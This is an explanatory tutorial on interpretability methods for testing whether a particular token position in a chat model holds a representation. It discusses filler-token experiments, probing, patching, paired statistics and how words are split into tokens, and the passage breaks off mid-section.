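# How to show that a particular token in a chat model carries a particular representation

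## What it means for a token to carry a representation

A chat model is a neural network that continues a conversation by predicting one piece of text, called a token, at a time. To do this, it computes many intermediate values. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how those values produce the output. They often suspect that the model has computed something, such as a fact or a partial sum, and want to find where in the text the model stores it. They usually state the result as "this token carries a representation of X", sometimes with "holds" or "encodes" in place of "carries".

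The question became more pressing when researchers found that some large models answer better if meaningless text, such as a row of dots, stands between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studies this effect in open models. One of its test questions is "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6, so the answer is 80. The prompt consists of the question, the dots and the word "Answer:", and the model has to produce the number immediately, with no written working. Suppose it gets 80 with the dots and a wrong answer without them. One possible explanation is that the model used the dots as scratch paper and that, say, the fourth dot held 74. The claim that a dot held 74 could mean several different things, and to tell them apart we need to know what the model has at a dot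 that could hold a number.

### Tokens, positions and layers

The model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special markers. The chat format inserts some of these markers around the turns of a conversation, such as the one that opens the assistant's reply. These are called template tokens, and the user normally never sees them. The whole conversation, markers included, forms one sequence, and a token's place in that sequence is its position. In a row of ten dots, the same token occurs at ten positions, so "the fourth dot" refers to a position. That position has to be found in the tokenised prompt, because a written symbol isn't always one token. In the counting sequences that Brauer and colleagues used instead of dots, the numeral 5 took up two tokens, while a dot with its space took up one.

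At each position the model keeps a vector, which is just a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision as

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is the contribution of the layer's attention part and f that of its feed-forward part. Each layer adds to what is already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The two contributions do different jobs: the feed-forward part works on one position at a time, whereas attention brings in information from other positions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across the text, and the feed-forward blocks as often transforming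 features and retrieving facts.

One written token corresponds to many states, one per layer. In the models that Brauer and colleagues read, each state has roughly 7,000 numbers and there are 60 layers, so the fourth dot alone has about 420,000 numbers. "The fourth dot held 74" is therefore incomplete until someone names a layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the residual stream at the first layer contains little more than the identity of the current token, and that by the final layer the prediction of the next token can be read from it. The fourth dot's state therefore begins as little more than "a dot" and ends as a prediction of the next token, so if it ever holds 74, it does so in the layers between.

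### Attention looks backwards, and the cache keeps what it finds

A dot can come to hold information about tungsten only through attention. At every layer, attention lets a position draw on its own state and the states of earlier positions, but never on later ones. This has a few consequences that matter in experiments.

The fourth dot can hold information about anything earlier in the conversation, including 74 and 6, the word "tungsten", the fact that the question is about chemistry, the number of dots so far, and the language of the system prompt. The state at "tungsten" cannot depend on carbon, because "carbon" comes later in the question, and the model cannot compute the sum 80 before it reaches that word. A dot is the same token in every prompt, so any difference between the fourth dot's state in a prompt about tungsten and its state in a prompt about gold must come from the earlier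 text through attention.

Depth also limits when later positions can use a result, because attention at layer 41 draws on what earlier positions had computed by layer 40. If 74 first forms at layer 40 of the fourth dot, later positions can use it only from layer 41 onwards. Extra dots therefore let the model do more computation in parallel without lengthening the chain of layers. Writing "74" in the reply would lengthen the chain, because the written token is fed back in at the first layer.

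A later position reads from an earlier one through keys and values, which the model computes from the earlier position's residual stream at each layer. The key helps determine how strongly later positions attend to that position, and the value is what they receive when they do. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's model library, the model can store these keys and values in a KV cache and reuse them, because new text cannot change the state of a token that has already been processed. In the row of dots, everything that "Answer:" can take from the fourth dot, directly or through the later dots, passes through the keys and values stored for that dot. An experimenter who edits those entries therefore covers every route, while leaving the positions before the fourth dot unchanged.

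### What "representation" adds

Much of machine learning uses the word "representation" loosely. Rai and colleagues use it interchangeably with "activation", and in that sense the fourth dot has a representation at every layer simply because it has a state at every layer, which no experiment is needed to show. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), points out that explanations of what models do usually need a more demanding sense, borrowed from the philosophy of cognitive science, and proposes three criteria for it. A pattern of activations represents a property if it bears information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

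The third criterion has a straightforward application. If the fourth dot represents tungsten's atomic number, there could be a run in which its state corresponds to 73, the later layers proceed as usual, and the model answers 79 because the dot's content is wrong.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a related set of four conditions: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. Yetman uses the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory where it was printed. A person who navigates by the map behaves in ways that depend on the streets but not on the ink supply, so the map represents only the streets. Someone who mopped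 up milk with it would be using the map but not its information. It is easy to make similar mistakes about a dot, by assuming that its state represents all the information it carries or that any use of the state is a use of that information.

Carrying information is a low bar. Yetman measures it as mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is entropy, the average surprise in learning a variable's value. Take an invented set of questions in which the first element is equally likely to be any of 64. Its entropy is 6 bits. If the fourth dot's state narrows the choice to two equally likely elements, 1 bit of uncertainty is left and the state carries 5 bits. But a state that distinguished only one half of the elements from the other would carry 1 bit, and anything above zero satisfies the condition as Yetman states it. (Yetman expects real cases to be well above zero.)

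*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the same worry, that correlations are easy to find and do not guarantee that a state specifically represents the thing in question. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) notes that if inputs and their representations correspond one to one, a mild assumption for a whole sequence, then anything that can be extracted from the prompt can also be extracted from the representation. If the prompt contains the word "tungsten", a sufficiently powerful reading tool could find traces of that word in the representation and supply the 74 itself, having in effect learned the periodic table. The argument applies less strictly to a single dot's state, which need not preserve the whole prompt, but the tool could still be supplying the number itself.

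### Six claims that sound alike

Most of the evidence comes from three techniques. Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a model's internal states. Ablation means removing or neutralising a state and measuring how the output changes. Activation patching means replacing a state in one run (the target run) with the state from another (the donor run).

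With these in hand, the remark about the fourth dot comes apart into six claims.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The added text improved answers | The model gets more questions of this form right with dots than without | The same questions with and without dots, and enough of them to rule out chance |
| The states at the added tokens, as a group, did the work | The gain depends on what the model computed at the dots | An intervention on all the dots' states that leaves the text alone |
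| X can be read at token t | 74 is decodable from the fourth dot at some named layer | A probe or similar readout that succeeds on new prompts |
| The model uses the state at t | A change to the fourth dot's state changes the answer | Ablation or patching at that dot alone |
| What it uses there is X | Exchanging 74 for 79 at that dot turns the answer from 80 into 85 | A swap between matched prompts that gives the predicted answer, with checks on whatever else the swap moved |
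| Only t carries X | No other position supplies the model with 74 | A search of the other positions, and a removal at t for which nothing else compensates |

Suppose the first claim is beyond doubt, and a model answers 300 of 1,000 such questions correctly without dots and 360 with them (the numbers are invented). The other five claims could still all be false.

The dots might improve accuracy without processing the question. Inserting them moves "Answer:" further from the question and gives the model other tokens to attend to, and either change could affect accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) therefore does not attribute such gains to extra computation alone. In one of its multiplication settings, the gain remained even when the filler tokens were prevented from attending to any earlier text. Under that restriction,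 a dot's state would be the same whether the question was about tungsten or gold. The dot could not represent 74 as a result of the question, but the 60 extra correct answers could still appear.

The dots might also matter as a group without any of them carrying 74. Perhaps they pass along the names "tungsten" and "carbon", and the model looks up both numbers at "Answer:". Or perhaps the useful information is spread across the row, with too little at any single dot to count as carrying it. When Baherwani and colleagues swapped states between two kinds of filler, patching a single position was not enough, which points in this direction.

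If a probe does find 74 at the fourth dot, the model may still never use it. The architecture alone rules out any effect on the answer if 74 appears at that dot only after the last layer, however reliably the probe recovers it. No later position reads that state, which serves only to predict the next token, and the prompt has already fixed that token as another dot. Later positions can read information from earlier layers, but this doesn't show that they read 74.

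Ablation would show that the model uses some information from a token's state, but not which information. If wiping the fourth dot's state makes the model wrongly answer 12, the model depended on that state. But the state may also contain the count of dots or a cue that a number comes next, and losing either could cause the wrong answer.

A swap is more informative because it predicts a particular wrong answer. For example, we can put the fourth-dot state from a donor prompt that asks about gold (atomic number 79), but is otherwise identical, into the tungsten run. If the model then answers 85, the swap transferred something specific to gold. That could be the name or the atomic number, because the swap moves everything that differs between the two runs at that position. If the dot carried only the name and the model looked up the number later, the answer would also be 85. To distinguish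 these cases, we would want a donor prompt that leads to 79 without naming an element.

The claim that only the fourth dot carries 74 is the hardest of the six to show, and in most cases probably the least likely to be true. The third and fifth dots may also hold the number, and the model can go back to the word "tungsten" in the question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful swap shows one sufficient way to change the output but leaves open whether there are others. Redundancy can also hide a state that the model uses. If two dots hold 74 and an experimenter wipes one, the answer may remain 80, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model did not use the state.

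A model can use a state even if no probe has found anything in it, so the table is not quite a ladder. If the model does use 74 at the fourth dot, then 74 is in some sense readable there, but a given probe may still miss it.

In a pilot count, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with what the methods could establish. They found that 53.5 per cent of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. In a typical case, a paper says that a model "encodes" something when a probe has shown only that it can be decoded. The figure calls for some caution because language models did the annotation with partial human checking, and it falls to 47 per cent if conventional phrases are treated more leniently. It also measures only wording, so it isn't evidence that half the findings are wrong. For readers of these papers, the experiment is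 a better guide to what was shown than the verb used to report it.

### An average over prompts and one token in one conversation

Each of the six claims can be about one run of the model on one prompt or about many prompts at once. "The fourth dot held 74" sounds like a claim about one run, but most published evidence concerns many prompts. Brauer and colleagues' maps of where numbers appear give, for each layer and position, the share of examples in which the readout's top number was the right one. We couldn't tell from a cell at 40 per cent (an invented value) whether the tungsten question was among the 40 per cent of examples where the readout was right.

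The same gap opens for interventions. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a component S on a single input x as

s(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

where M is some measure of performance, such as the probability of the right answer. The effect on a behaviour is the average of s(S, x) over many inputs. Say S is the state at the fourth dot and there are ten prompts. In five of them, replacing the state lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.2; in the other five it changes nothing. The average effect is 0.3, and no single prompt shows an effect of 0.3. If the replacement hurt five prompts by 0.4 and helped five by 0.4, the average would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average might write off a state that mattered every time.

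Under Harding's criteria, a pattern of activations across a set of inputs represents a property, while the vector on one input can misrepresent it. That seems right for the dots. A single list of 7,000 numbers does not mean 74 on its own. If it means 74 at all, that is because states at that position vary with the first element across many prompts and the rest of the model responds to the variation. Yetman's demand for robustness supports this view, since a state that held 74 should work for tungsten plus oxygen (82) as well as for tungsten plus carbon.

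Joshi and colleagues place single-run claims on the highest rung of a scale they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung holds associations, such as the success of a probe. The middle rung holds the effects of interventions, typically averaged over prompts. The highest holds counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in this very case had something been different. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactuals as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They are easier to test in language models than in most objects of study, such as patients, who cannot both take a drug and not take it. An experimenter can run the tungsten prompt twice with the same weights and tokens, edit one state in the second run, and observe the effect directly.

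The experimenter has to define "had the fourth dot not held 74", because the rerun cannot settle what it means. The first choice is what to put in place of the dot's state. Zeros, an average over other prompts and the state from the gold prompt may each give a different answer. The second choice is whether the fifth dot and those after it should recompute in response to the edit or stay as they were. Once both choices are fixed, the experimenter can measure the effect on this run. The result may not apply to the next conversation, where the model may hold the first number at the sixth dot, or retrieve it at "Answer:" without using the dots.

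## Measuring an overall improvement, and why it names no token

Research on filler tokens such as the dots usually begins by showing that adding or changing some text raises accuracy over many questions. It makes sense to measure this improvement first, because without it there may be nothing to explain. But the improvement is easy to measure badly, and even a perfect measurement can't single out a token.

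### Gains and losses on the same questions

Suppose a model answers 210 of 1,000 element sums correctly without dots and 240 with them (the numbers are invented). If both conditions use the same 1,000 questions, then the questions that the model got right both times or wrong both times cancel out, and

gain = share turned from wrong to right − share turned from right to wrong

The 3-point gain could come from 30 questions gained and none lost, which would make the dots look like a harmless aid that works on a few questions. It could also come from 90 gained and 60 lost. The outcome would then change on 150 questions, and any explanation of the effect would have to account for the losses too. In the extreme case, the model loses all 210 of its original right answers and gains 240 different ones. In real data, Brauer and colleagues found that the net gain in one model was small even though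 counting filler turned 135 of 1,500 two-element sums from wrong to right.

The split also affects how sure we can be that there is a gain at all. The usual tool is McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that changed. With b questions gained and c lost, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

which the experimenter compares with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For 90 gained and 60 lost, χ² is 5.6 and the p-value about 0.02. For 30 gained and none lost, χ² is 28. When few questions change, the exact version used in *MameLoshnLM* (2026) is safer. If the filler made no difference, each changed question would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss, and 30 heads in 30 tosses (or 30 tails) has a probability of about 2 in a billion.

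An experimenter who ignored the pairing and compared 21 per cent with 24 per cent would get a p-value of about 0.11 and might conclude that nothing had happened. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that two runs tend to agree on which questions are easy and which are hard, and that taking the difference question by question removes this shared variation. It also recommends a correction for questions that come in related groups. Element sums need this correction because a model that has tungsten's number wrong will fail every tungsten question, so 1,000 sums built from 60 elements provide less evidence than 1,000 independent questions would.

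The model's answers can also vary between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise, which an experimenter can measure by asking the same questions again, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If the model gets a question right half the time, with or without dots, and we ask it once in each condition, the question has a one-in-four chance of counting as gained and a one-in-four chance of counting as lost. So the 60 losses might be due to the dots, or they might be due to chance. Running the dotless condition twice would help to tell which. If about 60 questions are gained and about 60 lost between two identical runs, chance could account for all the losses and most of the 90 gains. For the same reason, a single flip on the tungsten question doesn't show that dots matter for that question. An experimenter who plans to look inside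 the model on it should first ask it perhaps twenty times in each condition.

A last hazard of trying many kinds of filler is that one may appear to matter by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found that rankings among several models held up only after accounting for both the pairing and the number of comparisons. The same applies to filler. If an experimenter tests 17 useless filler types at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about 58 per cent, treating the tests as independent.

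### Greenblatt's filler and repeated problems

Early results were mostly negative. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that the commercial models then available did no better with filler. Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that transformers could use filler on certain tasks after being trained to do so. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that many newer models benefit without such training.

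Greenblatt collected 907 fairly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from an American middle-school contest and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. Each prompt contained ten solved examples (a "10-shot" prompt; "zero-shot" means none), then an instruction to answer immediately with no reasoning, then the problem. Greenblatt followed the problem with nothing, with the numbers from 1 to 300, or with four more copies of the problem. Anthropic's interface also let Greenblatt start the model's reply with "Answer:", which is called prefilling, so the model only had to supply the number.

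Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2 per cent of the problems with nothing added, 51.0 per cent with the counting and 51.2 per cent with the repeats. Both gains have paired p-values below one in a million. An unpaired test on the same accuracies would give a p-value of about 0.01 for the gain from counting. If Greenblatt scored each problem once, a net gain of 53 problems with such a low paired p-value implies that the counting led the model to solve roughly 80 problems it had missed with nothing added, and to miss roughly 30 it had solved.

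The kind of filler hardly mattered for this model, since accuracy was 50 per cent with dots and 51 with 300 words of mock Latin. Length mattered more. With counting as the filler, accuracy was 49.0 per cent for a count to 30, 50.5 for 100, 51.5 for 1,000 and 50.2 for 3,000, so it rose smoothly, then levelled off and perhaps fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no gain. On a second set of 600 machine-generated arithmetic problems, giving Gemini 3 Pro ten copies of the problem raised its accuracy from 53.2 to 68.3 per cent, while counting to 100 lowered it to 31.8. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether counting made Gemini calculate worse or only stop answering in the required form.

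On Greenblatt's problems, Opus 4.5's scores with filler and with repeats were within a fifth of a percentage point of each other. These near-identical gains don't show how either kind of text helps, because the two give the model different things. In a second copy of the question, the state at "tungsten" can draw on "carbon", which it could not do in the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) proposes this explanation for the gains from repeated prompts, which it finds in 47 of 70 tests, with no losses. The explanation can't apply to a row of numbers, which contains no second "tungsten".

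### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested 13 models on 4-digit multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. They added a third task, counting the variables in code, for models that had not already mastered it. Each task had 1,000 fixed problems. To compare models, they used counting from 1 to 100 as the filler. They also tested 17 types of filler across tasks on three models, including animal names, Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, US states and random characters. They cut each type to about the same number of tokens.

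The reported gains reach 13 percentage points. With counting filler, Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on arithmetic and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on arithmetic but only 1.0 on multiplication, where it was already at 96 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and lost 1.8 on arithmetic. GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either.

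Baherwani and colleagues report one much larger gain, from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent on arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.6. But its interface does not allow prefilling, and when they asked the model to produce counting filler, it wrote out its reasoning in about 90 per cent of outputs. They discarded those outputs, which probably left the easier problems, and they flag the result for this reason. The distortion can be large. When they let Opus 4.5 write its own filler and kept only the answers without reasoning, 67.4 per cent were right, against 57.0 per cent when they prefilled the reply. Discarding answers also undoes the pairing, since the two conditions no longer cover the same questions.

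In the sweep on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, random numbers and digits of pi lowered multiplication accuracy in the zero-shot setting but raised it in the 10-shot setting. The filler types that helped most in the zero-shot setting did worst in the 10-shot setting. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 types hurt accuracy with no examples, and all 17 helped with ten. The examples contain the same filler as the question, so perhaps the model learns from them to expect a short answer after it. Whatever the reason, a gain from filler depends on the model, task and prompt as well as the filler. On nested arithmetic, the same model gained from none of the 17 types.

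Some of the largest effects had little to do with calculation. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6 per cent of the multiplication problems in the 10-shot setting, but almost none when the filler was animal names, fruits, colours or the NATO alphabet, because it dropped the short answer format and produced long outputs instead. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) describes a simpler failure of this sort. Accuracy fell when filler came after "Answer:" instead of before it, because the most likely continuation of a long row of filler is more filler. Filler can presumably also raise a score by helping the model keep to the format, so an experimenter should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

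Baherwani and colleagues then looked inside Qwen3-235B on the variable-counting task, where animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little. They ran the model with Fibonacci filler, replaced the states at the filler positions with states from a run with animal names, and measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed:

recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

Replacing the whole span of 100 tokens at a layer between 0 and 30 recovered over 90 per cent of the gap. At layer 50 it recovered about half, and from layer 70 onwards it recovered nothing. Replacing the state at a single position never recovered a meaningful amount. Similarly, a probe for the correct answer learned nothing useful from one position, but reached 70 per cent at layer 75 when given the average of the states over the whole span (chance was 20 per cent, and the best score without filler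 was 56.7 per cent).

The failure at single positions shows that no one position accounts for the advantage of animal names over Fibonacci numbers. One position could still hold a value the answer depends on, because the two runs had the same question and differed only in their filler. If some position held the same intermediate count in both runs, exchanging it would change nothing. At layer 0 the patch already recovered 95 per cent of the gap, while the probe was at chance. This recovery is unsurprising, because states that early contain little beyond the identity of the token, so patching them is close to replacing the filler with animal names.

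Counting filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication even when the filler could not attend to any earlier text, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that filler serves as scratch paper. In the zero-shot setting, the model scored 57.3 per cent without filler, 60.9 per cent with counting, and 60.7 per cent with counting that could not attend to earlier text. In another batch of runs, with a lower baseline, the three figures were 41.8, 47.2 and 48.8. Computation on the question at the filler tokens can't explain the gain in the blocked runs, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest shifts in attention or position instead. The finding covers one model, one task and one kind of filler, so it doesn't show that the gains in Opus 4.5 arise in the same way.

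### A similar gain with no added token

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, reach a similar conclusion from a contrasting experiment. They put a row of slashes between the system prompt and the question, where the slashes cannot carry any information from the question, and let the models write out their solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 72.4 to 75.0 per cent.

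Their explanation begins with attention in the first layer. A position divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens before it, so the slashes take a share from the real words. Because the slashes are all alike, what they contribute is nearly constant, and the attention output at a real word becomes

new output = λ × old output + a small constant shift

with λ somewhat below 1. This changes what the first feed-forward block receives, and fewer of its activations end up near zero. Shi and colleagues then removed the slashes and pushed near-zero activations outward directly, by random amounts. The same model scored 73.4 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B the direct change did slightly better than the slashes, at 45.8 per cent against 44.9, from a baseline of 43.0.

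The statistical evidence for this is weak. The rise from 72.4 to 73.4 per cent amounts to five problems. The researchers tuned the number of slashes, replacing the slashes with question marks lowered the same model's score to 69.6 per cent, and Llama's baseline on this benchmark varies between 35.4 and 43.0 per cent across their tables. The mechanism is also probably not the main one in Opus 4.5. When Baherwani and colleagues moved the filler in front of the question for that model, the gain on multiplication shrank from 8.9 points to 1.6, and a 6.7-point gain on arithmetic became a 1.6-point loss. Still, a random push on the activations contains no information about any problem, and if it can raise a score by as much as filler sometimes does, the higher score can't be evidence that the filler held information.

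### Three mechanisms with the same gain

In the example of the 1,000 element sums and ten dots, the rise from 210 to 240 could have happened because one dot, say the fourth, holds the first element's number and the model reads it from there at "Answer:". Several dots might instead hold copies, any of which would do. Or perhaps no dot holds the number, and the row of dots helps only through attention, position or answer format. An idealised model of each kind would behave as follows.

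| Questions right, of 1,000 | Only the fourth dot holds the number | Several dots hold copies | No dot holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dots | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Ten dots | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Ten dots, with the fourth dot's state wiped | 210 | 240 | 240 |
| Ten dots, none able to attend to the question | 210 | 210 | 240 |

An aggregate improvement consists of the first two rows, which are identical across the columns. Testing a million questions would measure the gain to a fraction of a point but give no reason to prefer one column. Knowing which questions changed wouldn't settle it either, because all three models could gain the same 90 questions and lose the same 60. The columns differ only in what happens when someone intervenes on the states. Even then, wiping one dot doesn't distinguish a model that stores copies of the number from one that stores no number at all. Real models may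 also combine the three, gaining some questions from a stored value and others from a steadier format.

Deleting dots from the prompt cannot distinguish the fourth dot in a row of ten from the seventh, because either deletion leaves the same nine dots. With counting filler, an experimenter can delete the "4" specifically, but this also breaks the sequence and moves everything after it forward, and the model may then do at "5" whatever it used to do at "4".

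### What experiments on text can still rule out

Edits to the text can't pick out a token, but they can eliminate some explanations of the gain, and they cost little.

Moving the filler in front of the question is the most informative of these controls. Filler there can set a mood or lengthen the prompt, but it can't process a question that comes after it. This move removed most of the gain for Opus 4.5, and Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler in this position on their tasks. That is good evidence against explanations in which any extra text would help. But the move also puts "Answer:" back beside the question, which removes any benefit from the distance between them, so the result is not yet evidence of stored values.

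Scrambling the filler tests whether the gain comes only from the number of added positions. If it does, filler of equal length should help equally. On sums with one remembered fact, Brauer and colleagues found that accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled counting and scrambled alphabets than with the ordered versions. Baherwani and colleagues found that 17 types of filler matched for length had very different effects. So the content matters in those settings. Disorderly text may be less useful for computation or may distract the model, but we can't tell which from the scores.

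Varying the number of added tokens shows whether the gain grows with it. Greenblatt's smooth curve is roughly what we'd expect if more positions meant more computation. A gradual shift of attention that becomes harmful when it goes too far could also produce that curve, and this is how Shi and colleagues explain why their gains collapse with long rows of slashes. A gain that appeared in full with one added token and never grew would be more interesting because there would be only one added token to examine, though that token might still have helped just by being present.

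The easiest rival explanation to rule out is the prompt's wording. Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler was there to give it extra space to process the problem, and that statement alone might raise the score. When Greenblatt kept the statement but left out the filler, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8 per cent, about the same as with neither. With the filler but no statement, it scored 50.4 per cent, so the tokens themselves make the difference, at least in that model.

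Someone with only API access can do all of this. They can send text to a model on a company's servers and read the reply, but can't see or edit the model's states. They could justifiably claim that counting to 300 between the problem and the answer raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on these 907 problems by about 6 points, give or take 2, and that the announcement did not cause the gain. They could not claim that the states at the filler produced the gain, because they can't change those states without also changing the prompt. Even the first claim depends on the service behaving consistently. On the same multiplication problems, Baherwani and colleagues got 99.3 per cent from Qwen3.5-397B through a commercial provider and 90.6 per cent when they ran the model themselves, a gap larger than most filler gains.

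An API user can repeat the experiment on an open-weight model, where the internal states are available, but the results may not apply to the original model. In the 10-shot setting, for example, counting was the best of the 17 fillers for Opus 4.5 but gave Qwen3-235B no improvement.

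## Choosing which token to test

With an open-weight model, an experimenter can read and edit the state at any position, so they have to choose where to look. The tungsten question with its ten dots is roughly 30 tokens long, which gives about 1,800 states in a model with 60 layers. Someone who examines all of them will almost always find a striking one to report, even if the model stores nothing of interest. Picking a few positions beforehand is safer, but it requires some idea of where models tend to keep information.

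The word that names a thing is often the wrong token to test, because the state at a token cannot reflect anything that comes after it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. At "Space", nothing yet indicates Seattle, since the text might be about to mention a space station or the film *Space Jam*. The model can retrieve facts about Seattle only at "Needle". In general, a position can hold a piece of information once everything that determines it has appeared, either earlier or at that position. A model can sometimes identify a thing sooner by predicting the rest of its name. Feucht and colleagues note that "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

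The wording of a prompt therefore affects which token to test. "What is the atomic number of tungsten" names the property first, so the model has the information it needs to retrieve 74 by the end of "tungsten". If the question were "For tungsten, what is the atomic number", the model might still retrieve 74 at "tungsten" along with other facts about the metal, but nothing up to that point would show that the user wants the atomic number.

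### Words in several pieces

A tokeniser might split "tungsten" into "t", "ung" and "sten", none of which means anything like tungsten. Researchers usually test the last piece of such a word, and decent evidence supports this choice.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokeniser splits into several tokens, and made nonsense words by shuffling the tokens while keeping typical endings at the end. A simple probe on the state at the last token told words from nonsense with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens, accuracy was only 61 per cent. The model apparently can't recognise most words until it reaches their last token.

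This doesn't show that the last piece holds the particular word. To test that, Kaplan and colleagues took the state at the last piece, inserted it as if it were a single token into a prompt to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote the whole word. With states from layers 5 to 7, it did so for 64 per cent of words. For about 23 per cent, no layer's state worked. The model may have no unified representation of those words, or it may have one that this method can't detect.

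Feucht and colleagues trained probes to identify the token at a position and the tokens just before it. The probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers at the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and at the last piece of split words, but not at other tokens. They think the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, since losing one kind of information doesn't prove that another has replaced it, but it fits well with the repetition experiment. The drop also means that an experimenter who looks for the spelling of "tungsten" at "sten" in a middle layer may find very little, even if the model has a good representation of the metal.

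The newest evidence comes from intervention experiments in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which split words that normally form a single token and compared the state at the last piece with the state for the intact word. Splitting "folder" into "fo" and "lder" gave a state very close to that of the intact word (a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction), but splitting "food" into "fo" and "od" gave a poor match (0.51). Further experiments used pairs of words with the same last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Copying one early layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the later state at "or" towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs in Llama 2, this single edit closed 53 per cent of the gap on average. In words of up to six pieces, the model still formed the representation of the whole word at the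 last piece, with the middle pieces passing information along. The same two-step process of attention followed by feed-forward computation appeared in all twelve models tested.

A model sometimes fails to assemble a word from its tokens. When "advanced" was split as "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When it was split as "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". If the model fails to assemble an element's name, a negative result at the name's last token is only weak evidence about where the model stores atomic numbers. Busigin and Pinter found that a simple readout from an early layer predicts whether assembly will succeed, so an experimenter could screen the names first. Their evidence covers only words that have a single-token form for comparison, not words that the tokeniser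 always splits.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models in six languages for a word's dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked") and for its inflection (such as past tense). When a word was split into several tokens, they probed the last one. Their study adds little support for this practice, because they adopted it from earlier work, including that of Kaplan and colleagues, and they list it as a limitation. Their results are more useful for choosing a layer. In English, inflection remained readable at nearly every depth, with accuracy around 0.9 or higher. The dictionary form was easiest to read in early layers and became harder to read later, so a null result in a late layer could reflect the layer rather than the token position. Even the early success may owe a lot to memorisation, because the probes did almost as well when each word form had an arbitrary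 label.

The position of the last piece also has to be right in every prompt. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) had to exclude one of its models because the tokeniser split some response words, so code meant to read the end of a response was reading the middle of a word.

### Punctuation and line breaks

The full stop is a reasonable token to test for a representation of a whole sentence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it is the earliest position where information about the whole sentence is available, so it is a natural place for the model to gather that information.

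The idea goes back at least to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which studied small models reading short stories about people who love or hate parties. At the end of each story, the model in effect had to predict whether one of them felt excited or nervous about an invitation. To find which tokens carried this information, the researchers swapped in values from a story with the opposite feelings, while holding the attention pattern fixed so that the model could not attend elsewhere. Swapping the values at the words of each phrase, but not at its comma, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38 per cent, and swapping only those at the commas reduced it by 37 per cent. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have stored the information there.

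They then ended each phrase with a full stop and inserted irrelevant sentences after it, such as one about a red hat. For each length of insertion, they compared the effect of swapping the full stops with the effect of swapping the phrases.

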